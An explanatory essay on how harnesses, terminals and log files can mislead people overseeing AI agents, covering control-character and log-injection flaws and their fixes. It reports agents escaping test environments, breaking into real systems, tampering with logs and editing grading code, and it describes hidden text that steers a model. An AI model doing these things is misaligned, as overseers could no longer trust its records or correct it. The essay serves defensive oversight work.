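# Can human overseers trust the consoles and logs that display AI agent activity?

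## From an agent's action to what the overseer sees

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a command shell, a web browser or an email service. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and test computer systems for weaknesses. The overseer, the person responsible for what an agent does, rarely sees the work itself. Overseers watch terminal output, answer permission prompts or read logs later, and judge the agent by what appears there.

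A language model by itself only produces text. To change a file or send an email, it produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. A separate program, the *harness*, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. The harness usually also writes the *transcript*, the step-by-step record of one run's messages, tool calls and results.

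Sources define "scaffold" and "harness" differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tools that the model works from and "harness" for the program that makes the agent run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two as synonyms. The guide clearly distinguishes a transcript from an outcome, which matters more for oversight. An agent may end its run by telling a customer that the flight is booked, but the transcript alone cannot show whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

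### Who reads these records, and why

Some overseers monitor the agent while it works. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news item on a usage study by Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users check fewer individual actions but interrupt more often when something seems off. People who work this way depend heavily on the display, because they don't look closely at steps that appear ordinary. Software now does some of the monitoring too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs and alerts a person. Approval is a narrower task. The harness pauses before a risky tool call, and a person allows or refuses it based on a short description.

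Evaluators read transcripts to learn how an agent got its score on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks report only a pass or a fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this discards the evidence needed to interpret the score. Some agents have passed by finding the answers in online write-ups or by editing the code that graded them, and others have failed because a tool was broken. A pass can also hide harm, even when the agent didn't cheat. For example, some customer-service agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount.

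Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as their worked example. In this test, the agent plays an airline's service clerk who talks to a simulated passenger, consults a database and must follow a written policy. They looked at runs by 13 models, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the stronger models did relatively badly. They gave the transcripts to language-model judges and then checked every task by hand. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The test usually measures the share of tasks that a model gets right on all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%.

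The transcripts also separated models that the scores did not. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, yet GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy when a passenger kept pushing for an exception. (That comparison rests on 13 tasks, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.)

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmark design cannot eliminate broken tasks, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This seems right. A harder problem is that nobody can read thousands of transcripts without help from language models, which also make mistakes when judging them. In the airline study, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks on the hand-checked list but also flagged 12 sound ones. That is good enough for a first pass whose results a person then checks, which is how the researchers used it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026),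 in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, similarly use logs to check whether an evaluation worked as intended.

Incident reviewers come last, after something has gone wrong. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had reached the open internet during a test and broken into a real organisation's systems. Nobody had noticed these cases before the review. The company concedes that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. For the OpenAI incident, investigators from the evaluation organisation METR (2026) and from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises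 for six days to establish what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

All of this reading assumes that the record is sound. Kirgis and colleagues tell evaluators to confirm that the harness has not left out significant parts of a run, but they offer no way to find a part that it dropped without a trace. A small example shows how that can happen.

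### One file edit in five stages

Suppose an overseer asks an agent to raise a timeout in a settings file from 30 seconds to 60. To carry out this action, the model produces a tool call with the file's name, the old line and the new one, and the harness changes the file. The harness then writes an entry about the action, which goes into storage. A viewer turns the stored data into what appears on a screen, a step called *rendering*, and a person reads the result.

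The record of an agent's action can differ from what happened from the very first step, because a tool call is only a request. The file may be locked, the text to be replaced may not match, or the path may lead somewhere unexpected. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists a fix for the last problem in version 2.1.251. Before the fix, if a link inside the working folder changed after the permission check, the agent's file tools could read or write outside the location the overseer had approved.

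The harness then records the action. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness writes the record. They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omits some events. It accepts one tool call at a time, so when a model sends three in one reply, it rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps caused by this or by a rejected argument appeared in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The rejected calls never ran, so no file changes went unrecorded, and almost all the misleading records in the study came from this one harness. Still, a reviewer who wants to know what the agent *attempted* would find one timeout edit in the transcript and no sign of the earlier attempts.

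An entry can also be too incomplete to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits both the query and the data returned. The equivalent for the timeout would be an entry that shows an edit to the settings file without the old or new value.

The log entry also has to survive until somebody needs it. The Claude Code release that repaired the file tools also fixed a bug that could let a session that had moved to another folder silently overwrite an existing transcript with the same identifier. With that bug, the harness could have recorded the timeout edit correctly, and a later session could still have erased the record. The same release changed how the harness stores command output, so that a command running in the sandbox (a restricted area meant to contain it) cannot replace the file that holds its own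 output.

A rendering fault makes the display wrong or incomplete but leaves the stored data unchanged. In January 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that after the agent finished reading a file, the chat window showed the word "Read" without the file name (*In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*). A reply on the forum confirmed the problem.

Sometimes the omission is a design choice. When Claude Code stopped listing full file paths in its default view, one user objected on the discussion site Hacker News that he had relied on seeing the files to know when to step in. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the paths were still available in verbose mode. Both have a point, since a display that prints everything is unreadable, but most overseers will never see what the default leaves out. Anthropic's later release notes (2026)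 show the company making some of this visible again. Since the end of October, users have been unable to approve a call from Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions unless they can read it in full. This restriction also covers calls that the terminal window is too short to show.

The person who finally reads the record of an agent's actions has limited patience. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's steps. Summaries shortened the lists but could hide mistakes in execution. The researchers built an interface to make the detail easier to navigate, and it raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong.

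Many people skip the list and read only the agent's closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logged tool calls across 5,851 real coding sessions. A message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The first figure comes from a strict method that counts each statement toward at most one action, so "I updated the tests" covers a single edit even if the agent made ten. Summaries are also supposed to leave things out. More troublingly, coverage was no different in sessions that people later had to correct, so an overseer cannot take a fuller message as a sign that the work went well.

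### Fidelity, integrity and completeness

People who call a log "reliable" may mean several things. *Fidelity* means a record or display matches what happened. *Integrity* means nobody has changed the record since it was written. *Completeness* means the record includes every relevant action.

The timeout edit shows how a log can lack completeness, fidelity or integrity while having the other two. Suppose the agent raised the timeout to 60 and then edited a test to expect 60. A log that correctly records only the settings change, and is never altered, has fidelity and integrity but is incomplete. If the harness logs both edits but writes 90 where the file has 60, the log is complete and has integrity but lacks fidelity. If an engineer then corrects the 90 by hand, the log gains fidelity but loses integrity, because every later reader has to trust the engineer. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal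 later changes to their entries, help only with integrity. Dai and colleagues stress that this protection is no evidence that the original entry was true.

A detail missing from a log can make it impossible to tell whether an agent followed a rule. Nian and colleagues point out that when a computer checks a log against a rule, it can find that the agent complied, that the agent broke the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, a rule might allow the agent to edit files only inside the project folder. If the harness never logs file locations, no one can tell whether any edit complied, and more entries of the same kind will not help.

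Missing steps can change the meaning of the remaining steps. In another of their examples, a log shows an agent looking up customer records and then sending an email, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or a way around the policy.

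### Where the errors come from

Some errors in what the overseer sees come from text that strangers wrote. Agents handle a lot of it, including web pages, emails, file names and the output of other programs. A terminal may interpret certain characters in this text as display instructions, and a log viewer may show a line of it as a genuine entry. The overseer can then see something false even when the agent did exactly what was asked. The remedy is to process such text before it reaches a screen or a log so that it can only appear as text.

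Other errors, like the overwritten transcripts and the missing file names, are faults in the harness or the viewer that can occur without anyone intending them. Developers can test for these faults and repair them, but a harness that drops an entry will not log the omission. Overseers need an *independent record* to find the gap, meaning an account of the agent's actions from a component that neither the agent nor its harness controls. For the timeout edit, an operating system monitor that records every change to the disk would be enough, provided the agent cannot alter those records.

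Sometimes the agent is the source of misleading information. Its summary may be mistaken, or it may do something worse. Anthropic has published case studies that include an agent altering records and an agent mislabelling a transcript. Cleaning up outside text does not prevent this, and neither does a flawless harness if the agent can edit the harness's files. The record has to be stored where the agent cannot change it, and overseers have to check the agent's statements against it.

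A remedy for one source of error can be useless against another, or make things worse. For example, sealing a log that already contains a forged line preserves the forgery and makes it seem somewhat more credible.

So it helps to ask what produced each part of a display or log, and whether that source could be wrong. A single screen often combines several sources. When the timeout job ends, the model writes the sentence announcing the new value. The model also wrote the tool call shown above it, which the harness copied into the transcript. The line confirming a successful edit is the harness's report of what the tool returned. If the screen also shows a comparison of the file before and after the edit, and a separate program made it from the file itself, the overseer has one piece of evidence that comes from neither the agent nor its harness.

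## Control characters that change what a terminal shows

Programmers often run coding agents in a terminal, a window that receives one stream of characters from a program and displays it as text. The terminal treats some of these, called *control characters*, as instructions. One starts a new line and another rings a bell. The escape character begins a longer instruction, and the terminal doesn't print the letters and digits that belong to it. These longer instructions can set a colour, move the cursor anywhere on the screen or erase what is already there.

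### Why text and instructions share a stream

Control characters are older than screens. Since 1870, telegraph codes have included one that rings a bell to alert the operator at the receiving end. Telegraph lines carried one character at a time, so instructions to the machine had to be sent in the same stream as the text. ASCII, the character code later shared by computers, reserves 32 codes for control, plus one for "delete". Video terminals kept this scheme, and each manufacturer added its own screen instructions until a common set, the ANSI escape codes, appeared in the 1970s. Digital Equipment Corporation's VT100, launched in August 1978, was one of the first terminals to support the ANSI codes, and support for them was widespread by the early 1980s. The terminal window on a modern laptop is a program that imitates these machines.

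A terminal receives no information about who wrote a character, so it cannot distinguish an instruction in a stranger's file from one sent by the program the user started.

A program that copies 100 files might keep a running count on one line. It first prints "100 files left". After copying one file, it sends a carriage return, the control character that moves the cursor back to the start of the line, and prints "99 files left" over the old text. The new text is one character shorter, so the last letter of the old text stays on the screen and the line reads "99 files leftt". Programmers avoid this by having the program also send an instruction that erases the rest of the line. When the count reaches zero, the screen shows only the last of the 101 messages the program sent.

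Users want a terminal to replace an old count with the new one. The screen shows the result of processing the program's output in order, not a copy of everything the program sent, and most of the text is gone by the time anyone looks. The feature that overwrites an old count can just as easily overwrite a warning or a file name.

### Advisories for ordinary software

The progress display in version 7.9 of OpenSSH, a standard package for remote access, had this problem, according to *CVE-2019-6109 Detail* from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The display printed file names from the server without encoding them, which a malicious server could use to hide that it was sending additional files. The flaw affected only scp, the package's file-copying program, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-6109*. Aqua Security's *CVE-2019-6109* (2019) lists two severity scores out of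 ten, a medium 6.8 from NVD and a low 3.1 from Red Hat.

The kubectl case is closer to agent oversight. Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines, and kubectl is the command-line tool administrators use to see what those machines are doing. NVD's *CVE-2021-25743 Detail* (2022) states that kubectl did not neutralise control sequences in the raw data it printed, including the free-text fields of the events Kubernetes reports. The text of one event could therefore rearrange the list of events an administrator was viewing. Kubernetes scored the flaw's severity at 3.0, which is low, and NVD agreed.

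MITRE's *ANSI escape characters in kubectl output are not being filtered* (2021) dates the public disclosure of the flaw to May 2021. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2021-25743 k8s.io/kubernetes* (2022) reports that an early build of version 1.26 fixed it and that every earlier version was vulnerable. NVD's list of affected versions stops at 1.18.0, whereas *CVE-2021-25743* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, includes 1.25.0 and early builds of 1.26. An administrator who checked only NVD would have wrongly concluded that version 1.20 was safe.

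Until recently, Git, which tracks changes to source code, passed messages from the server it connects to straight to the terminal, including any control characters. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-52005*, published in January 2025, a malicious server could hide or misrepresent information, or mislead the user into running an untrusted script. Red Hat's *CVE-2018-1000021* had already described the same behaviour. OSV's *CVE-2024-52005* (2025) gives the later advisory a high score of 7.5, but Red Hat's *CVE-2024-52005* rates it only moderate because it "primarily affects informational messages" and the user still has to be tricked into acting.

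Red Hat's reasoning is fair as an estimate of damage to a computer, but for oversight it is grounds for concern, because overseers rely on informational messages. A flaw that corrupts only those messages can leave the machine unharmed and still make monitoring it pointless.

### When the reader is a model

The harness sends each command's output to the agent's model as a string of characters, not as the screen displays it. Unless the harness cleans up the output first, the model in the file-copying example receives all 101 messages while the overseer sees one. The overseer then judges the model's response without having seen everything the model received.

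Tool descriptions raise the same difficulty before the agent has done anything. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets separate programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to an agent. Each server sends a description of its tools, which the model reads before using any of them. *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that Claude Code's terminal display could hide text from the user that the model still read. The firm tested version 0.2.76, which did no filtering. Anthropic has released many versions since, so the result is evidence about the design problem more than about the current product.

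Tools that filter text containing control characters do so at different points. Git now filters it just before printing. The security company Zscaler cleans the results of its MCP server before sending them. Trail of Bits built a wrapper that sits between the server and the agent. Where each tool sits and what it does with the characters it finds determine what it catches.

### Visible placeholders

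The simplest defence is to replace each control character with something printable. A European standard of 1968 gave each one its own printed symbol for debugging, though programmers now mostly use abbreviations such as ESC. Once those three letters replace the escape character, the terminal has no instruction to carry out, so it displays them and everything after them as text.

Deleting the control character would also disable the instruction, but the overseer would see no sign that it had been there. A placeholder in the middle of a tool description gives the overseer a reason to look harder at whoever supplied it. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), which announces the firm's wrapper mcp-context-protector, explicitly chooses a placeholder over deletion.

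Placeholders clutter the output. Many programs colour their text, so every coloured word in a test report gets a code on each side, and the file counter turns into 101 messages with codes between them. Users who see this all day will switch the placeholders off. Trail of Bits seems to have expected this, because the wrapper's placeholder feature is optional in ordinary use. It comes on automatically only when the user reviews a server's tool descriptions, which have no good reason to contain colour.

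Placeholders also lose information. The kubectl repair, reproduced in openSUSE's *File escape-terminal-special-characters-in-kubectl-112553.patch of Package kubernetes1.25*, replaces the escape character and the carriage return with readable placeholders. According to a comment in the code, this cannot be reversed. If the original text contained the same printable characters as a placeholder, the two look identical afterwards. That is acceptable for an administrator glancing at events, but may not be for an investigator. The repair also replaces only those two characters, so it does not protect against others that its author did not anticipate.

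### A short list of permitted formatting

The opposite approach blocks all terminal instructions except a few harmless ones. Git's developers debated this approach for a year and a half, and their arguments apply almost unchanged to agent consoles.

Johannes Schindelin (2025), a Git developer, proposed in January 2025 that Git let colour codes through and show other control characters as placeholders. Git for Windows already did this. All but one of the reviewers on the project's security list had declined to include the change in the main edition's emergency release because they feared breaking setups that relied on the old behaviour. Several wanted terminal developers to deal with the problem instead.

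brian m. carlson (2025) set out the case against in a reply on the mailing list. People who push code to a server often trigger checks there, and the tools that run the checks send back progress bars and clickable links. A filter would garble this output in ways that users would find confusing and hard to reproduce. It would also solve only a small part of the problem, because the same characters can reach the screen when someone logs in to an untrusted machine, downloads a page or displays a file. carlson did not accept that Git had a vulnerability at all, and thought that terminals with unsafe features should fix them.

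Schindelin had already answered in the proposal that a terminal cannot distinguish the control characters Git sends on purpose from those it relays from a server. This seems to me decisive for putting the filter in Git, and it is hard to see how a better terminal would get around the problem. Git can distinguish its own text from the server's before it merges them into one stream, but nothing further along can separate them afterward.

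An agent's harness is in a similar position to Git, because it can distinguish the text it wrote from text that came from a tool. It is better placed than Git in one respect, because it also collects the output of every command the agent runs, including commands that log in to another machine, download a page or display a file. A filter in the harness would therefore cover the cases that carlson rightly said a filter in Git would miss.

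The compromise spread slowly. *Adds the option to sanitize sideband channel messages* (Pohořelský, March 2025) adapted the Windows filter for Linux distributions but left it off by default. Patrick Steinhardt (2026) pointed out that GitLab.com, one of the large code-hosting sites, sends no control sequences except colours, so a strict default would not affect its users. Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano (2026), planned to keep the filter off until Git 3.0, but in May 2026 turned it on in the main development version to see whether anyone complained, and was ready to withdraw it if many people did. Hamano's announcement of Git 2.55 on 29 June 2026 lists the strict filter as the default, eight years after the first advisory number.

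By then the filter had been in a test version since March without complaints serious enough to stop it. This is mild evidence that carlson overestimated the disruption, though few people run test versions of Git, and those who do are unusually able to fix their own settings. Git also reduced the disruption by letting users allow cursor movement or erasing separately and set different rules for different servers. However, users who want to keep the terminal bell from a server still have to allow every control character from that server.

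Colour is the weak point of the list, because text in the same colour as its background is invisible. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*, an overview of the firm's research, includes invisible text among the effects of terminal codes. Schindelin's reasoning, preserved in AlmaLinux's *git 2.52 sanitize sideband channel messages.patch*, is that colours are very unlikely to be essential to misleading anyone. An agent console can prevent colour from hiding text more easily than Git can, either by replacing the colours in tool output with its own or by enforcing a minimum contrast. The overseer then loses the red and green of a test report, or sees them in slightly different shades.

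### A raw view beside the rendered one

Any filter discards some information, so the harness should keep the original output and let the overseer open it. This raw view has to show control characters as placeholders, because executing them would reproduce the rendered view. The viewer can draw the placeholders in a way that ordinary text cannot imitate, such as in separate boxes, so that the exact original output can be recovered from the view. A viewer needs to take the same precaution when a person later opens a log file that contains control characters.

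Few overseers will open the raw view without a reason, because it is long and dull. In the file-copying example, it consists of 101 nearly identical messages. A harness could give them a reason by comparing the text the model received with the text left on the screen and flagging output where the two differ. Progress counters would trigger the flag constantly, so the comparison would need to ignore small changes to a line that keeps its general form. An attacker could then try to make hidden text resemble a counter, but the flag would still direct overseers to a few outputs, so they would not have to read everything twice.

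### Filtering at the tool boundary

A filter on the display protects the person but does not change the model's input. mcp-context-protector passes messages between the agent's application and an MCP server, so it can check each one before it reaches the model. When its placeholder feature is on, the model and the overseer receive the same altered text.

Some files legitimately contain control characters, and an agent repairing a terminal program may need to read them exactly. If the harness replaces them with placeholders in the model's input and the agent copies a placeholder into an edit request, the old text in the request won't match the file and the edit will fail. Tool descriptions rarely need control characters, so a harness can filter them for both the model and the overseer. For file contents, it is safer to give the model the exact text and show the overseer placeholders in the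 same positions.

The wrapper also blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its instructions and tool descriptions, so unreviewed descriptions don't reach the model. After the review, it stores the approved version. If a tool's description later changes, the wrapper blocks that tool, and if the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. Trail of Bits argues that a scanner checking only the first installed version would miss hostile text in an update. An optional setting sends tool responses to a detector of malicious instructions and holds suspicious ones until the user has reviewed them.

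This puts a lot of work on the user. Some companies change their tool descriptions whenever their products change, and Trail of Bits concedes that people who face constant reviews will start to miss signs of malice or stop using the wrapper. It recommends that security engineers review the changes centrally where updates are frequent. The wrapper also doesn't have access to the full conversation, so it can't check whether a tool call fits what the user asked for.

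mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a blogger's comment on the release, doubts that developers will adopt it. They would have to set up their servers through the wrapper instead of through the application they already use, which cuts them off from the application's own catalogue of tools. Chaining several such wrappers isn't really feasible, in mbgsec's view, and a developer who can have only one will choose a product that also offers monitoring and caching. That is a prediction about the market, and a plausible one. It suggests that filtering belongs in the products developers already use.

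A stronger reason to build the filter into the harness is that the wrapper handles only MCP traffic. When a coding agent runs a shell command through its harness's built-in tool, the output bypasses the wrapper. An overseer who has installed the wrapper and sees clean tool descriptions may reasonably but wrongly assume that the rest of the screen is clean too.

### Invisible characters that are not instructions

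Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, includes characters with no visible shape. Some mark where a word may break or control how neighbouring letters join. Others set the direction of text so that Hebrew and English can share a line. These can make characters appear in a different order from the order in which they are stored. None of these invisible characters is a terminal instruction, so a filter that replaces only the escape character lets them all through. They can cause problems in a web page or chat window as easily as in a terminal.

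The model receives these characters as input even when the person sees nothing. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, the documentation for the company's MCP server, illustrates the danger using fields that administrators can edit freely, such as the description of a firewall rule. Hidden characters in such a field could lead an agent to follow planted instructions. The server therefore cleans all text in every tool result. It removes invisible characters, direction controls, and characters that Unicode has not assigned or has reserved for private use. A later stage handles web-page markup.

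Zscaler's list of characters to remove leaves out tabs, line breaks and the carriage return, because descriptions may run over several lines. The carriage return is one of the two characters that kubectl's developers chose to replace, because it lets later text overwrite earlier text. Both choices are defensible, since Zscaler is protecting a model, which reads the overwritten text anyway, while kubectl's developers were protecting a person at a terminal. An agent console has both kinds of reader, so it needs both filters.

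Removing invisible characters damages some legitimate text. Persian spelling uses one to keep letters within a word from joining, and many emoji are made of simpler emoji joined by another. Zscaler's filter removes both. It also removes invisible characters silently, so an overseer who reads the cleaned description of a firewall rule cannot know that it ever contained any.

Showing a placeholder for every invisible character would preserve the evidence but make a page of Persian unreadable. A console could instead display ordinary prose unchanged with a count of its invisible characters beside it, and use placeholders only in commands, file names and code, where such characters are rarely needed. A few dozen in a Persian paragraph are normal, but several hundred in a one-line English tool description would be reason to stop the agent.

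## Log files with forged or missing entries

Many programs write their logs as plain text, with one entry on each line. Text from outside the program can also contain line breaks, so if the program copies it into the log unchanged, a reader may mistake part of it for a separate entry. This flaw is called *log injection* and is number 117 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of common software flaws. MITRE's *CWE-117* defines it as building a log message from external input without neutralising characters that have a special meaning in the log. The entry was titled "Log Forging" until 2008, and many security engineers still use that name.

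### How two entries become three

Suppose a customer-service agent handles refund requests, and its harness keeps a plain-text log in which every line starts with the time. The harness writes two entries. The first quotes a customer's message, and the second records that the agent paid the customer $400. But the message contained a line break, followed by a time and a sentence in the log's usual style saying that a supervisor had approved the refund. An overseer who opens the file sees what look like three entries and concludes that a supervisor approved the payment.

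A log can contain a forged approval even when the harness quoted the customer's text correctly and nobody changed the file afterwards. Even a careful reader can't detect the forgery, because a genuine approval would have produced exactly the same characters.

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, illustrates the flaw with a log of failed logins. A guest fails to log in once, but the log shows two failed attempts, the second by an administrator. MITRE lists several uses for forged entries, including covering an attacker's tracks, skewing statistics and making someone else appear responsible. If software reads the log, unexpected characters can also make the whole file unusable.

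### Structured formats and escaping

The usual remedy is to store each entry in a structured format and *escape* the data, which means rewriting any character that could be mistaken for structure. JSON, for example, stores an entry as a set of named fields, with text between quotation marks. A program that writes correct JSON replaces each line break in the text with a backslash and the letter n. It also puts a backslash before any quotation mark in the text, so the customer cannot close the message field early and start a new one. The supposed approval stays inside the message field of the first entry, and the overseer counts two entries.

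JSON also doubles every backslash in the original text, so software can reverse the escaping and recover exactly what the customer wrote. The placeholders in the kubectl repair do not allow this.

JSON gives no protection if a program assembles it without escaping the values. In January 2023, the Apache Tomcat project, which makes a widely used web server for Java programs, disclosed such a mistake. The server did not escape some values in its JSON error reports. Some of those values could come from users, so users could break or manipulate the reports. A JSON log built the same way would have the same weakness.

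MITRE also recommends validating input by accepting only what fits a strict specification and rejecting or converting the rest. OpenSSF's corrected example does this for usernames. It works less well for an agent's log, because customers can write anything in a message, and a harness that left out suspicious messages would discard evidence of a possible attack, which escaping would keep. MITRE warns against relying on a list of known bad inputs, since the list will probably miss at least one.

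Even correct escaping can fail if the program that reads the log assumes a different character encoding (the scheme that turns stored numbers into characters) from the one used to write it. A character that was harmless when written may then be read as part of the log's structure. MITRE advises specifying the encoding so that the reading program doesn't have to infer it.

### Log messages that change the reader's screen

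A forged entry misleads readers through its wording. Logged text can also contain control characters, which take effect when someone views the log in a terminal. Two popular packages for building websites had this problem in 2025.

*CVE-2025-55754* (Thomas, 2025) is the Tomcat project's announcement that Tomcat did not escape control characters in its log messages. If Tomcat ran on Windows in a console that obeyed these characters, an attacker could use a specially crafted URL to change the console display and the clipboard contents, then try to trick the administrator into running a command. The project found no way to do this on other operating systems but did not rule it out. Versions 11.0.11, 10.1.45 and 9.0.109 fix the flaw. Many 8.5 releases also have it, but the project had already stopped supporting them.

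According to Apache Tomcat's list of security fixes, the project received a report of the flaw on 5 August 2025, released a fix in version 10.1.45 on 8 September and disclosed the flaw on 27 October. In the seven weeks between the fix and the disclosure, administrators who had not updated had no public notice that the console could be misleading.

The Tomcat team rates the flaw low, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives it 9.6 out of ten, or critical, in MITRE's *Apache Tomcat*, the flaw's official record. CISA rated the attack as easy and the potential damage as high in every category, which is reasonable if the administrator runs the attacker's command. The lower rating makes more sense for the many servers whose logs nobody watches in a Windows console. To decide how urgent the update is, an overseer should therefore check how people in the organisation read the log, which neither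 rating can reflect.

The second flaw was in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications. Its Active Record component looks up database records, often using an identifier taken from the web address a visitor requested. Ruby on Rails' *[CVE-2025-55193] ANSI escape injection in Active Record logging* explains that the component could log this identifier without escaping it, so any control characters in it reached the terminal if the log was sent directly there. The developers fixed this in versions 8.0.2.1, 7.2.2.2 and 7.1.5.2. OSV's *GHSA-76r7-hhxj-r776* (2025) dates the advisory to 13 August and rates the flaw's severity 5.3, or medium.

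Correct JSON encoding would have neutralised the escape character in both cases, but only while the text stayed in JSON. A log viewer that decodes the message restores the original characters, so it has to filter them before printing the message in a terminal.

### The same flaw on agent platforms

Software for running agents has these problems too. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for the Agent Mesh platform, warns that outsiders can influence several fields in the platform's audit log. The user's identifier comes from a login token, and the names of the tool and the agent come from the content of requests. These fields look like internal labels, so a reader is unlikely to suspect them.

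By default, Agent Mesh writes its audit log in JSON, which escapes values such as the user identifier. An operator can choose another format, but Solace warns that plain text, comma-separated files and some converters can bring log injection back. Someone who controlled the user identifier could then add line breaks or false fields. The platform checks the format when it starts and, if it isn't JSON, prints a warning that "custom handlers may re-introduce log injection". This is weak protection, because an overseer who reads the log months later will probably never see the warning. The risk also returns if someone exports a JSON log to another format for an auditor without escaping the values.

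Versions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, before 2026.2.13 had a log injection flaw, according to CIRCL's *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026). They logged some details supplied by anyone who tried to connect, even when the connection failed, without cleaning them or limiting their length. The main risk was that a language model used for debugging might read the log and follow instructions a stranger had planted there. The advisory rates the flaw as low severity because it has little effect where no model or other automated tool reads the logs.

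That condition is becoming harder to meet, since evaluators already use models to read transcripts that are too long for people. Escaping protects a model less than it protects a conventional program. A program that reads JSON treats everything inside a message field as data, but a model may recognise the field's boundaries and still act on a sentence inside it.

OpenClaw's fix removes control and invisible formatting characters and shortens long values. A short instruction in plain English could still get through, and the shortening discards part of what the stranger sent. The advisory addresses the danger more directly by also recommending that users treat logs as untrusted input and not automatically carry out instructions derived from them. A model that reviews logs should therefore be able to report what it finds but not act on it without a person's approval.

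### Entries left out by design

Escaping doesn't help with events that never reach the log. Agent Mesh omits some information on purpose. Its audit records include who used which tool, when, for how long and whether the call succeeded, but not the tool's inputs, the prompts or the model's replies. Solace omits these to protect privacy. If an agent looks up a patient or a customer, the log shows the lookup without copying personal details into another system. For the refund agent, however, an overseer would see that the payment tool ran but not whether it paid $40 or $400.

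The operator's settings can remove more entries. Agent Mesh records permission to use a tool at the "debug" level, which is for routine detail, and a refusal at the "warning" level. The audit log has no threshold of its own, so an operator who discards debug messages to save space also discards the record of every permission granted. An operator can also turn auditing off for a component. The platform still enforces its access rules but records no audit events. It writes one line to the ordinary log to show that auditing is off, but an overseer would have to know to look for it.

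Solace gives each audit event a number that rises by one, along with an identifier for the process that wrote it. If entries 41 and 43 arrive at the company's log store without 42, the overseer can suspect that 42 was lost on the way. Two kinds of loss would leave no gap in the numbering. If the last few entries of a run disappear, no later number shows that they existed. And if the software never creates an entry, it never assigns a number. Agent Mesh writes its tool-execution entry only after the tool returns, so a crash during a payment could leave no such entry, even if the money had already gone out.

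### The Copilot audit gap

A log entry can also omit important details. The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's documents and email. Microsoft states in its documentation that the audit record of each exchange refers to all the files and other resources Copilot accessed to produce its answer.

In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found that Microsoft's Copilot could use a file without the audit log showing it, and that this could happen by accident. His article, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, describes the log as empty. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, explains more exactly that Copilot did produce an audit event, but the event did not name the file. An auditor could therefore see that an employee had used Copilot but not that Copilot had opened, say, the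 salary list. Because the event itself was recorded, a check for missing event numbers would not have caught the omission.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on 4 July. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed the company trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the day after. heise's *AI assistant* notes that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the problem publicly before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

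The dispute was about whether to tell customers. Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE, the public catalogue number that normally accompanies a notice about a flaw. Microsoft first replied that it issues CVEs only when customers have to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. This contradicted the policy in Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which promised CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had anything to install. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft answered that it had classed the flaw as "important", one step below critical. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

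Korman accepts that the second answer followed Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong. The catalogue's rules, which Microsoft quoted in 2024, call for a number if a flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the supplier needs to assess the risk. Korman argues that the second condition applied, because companies use audit logs to investigate leaks, provide evidence in lawsuits and meet legal duties such as those in HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

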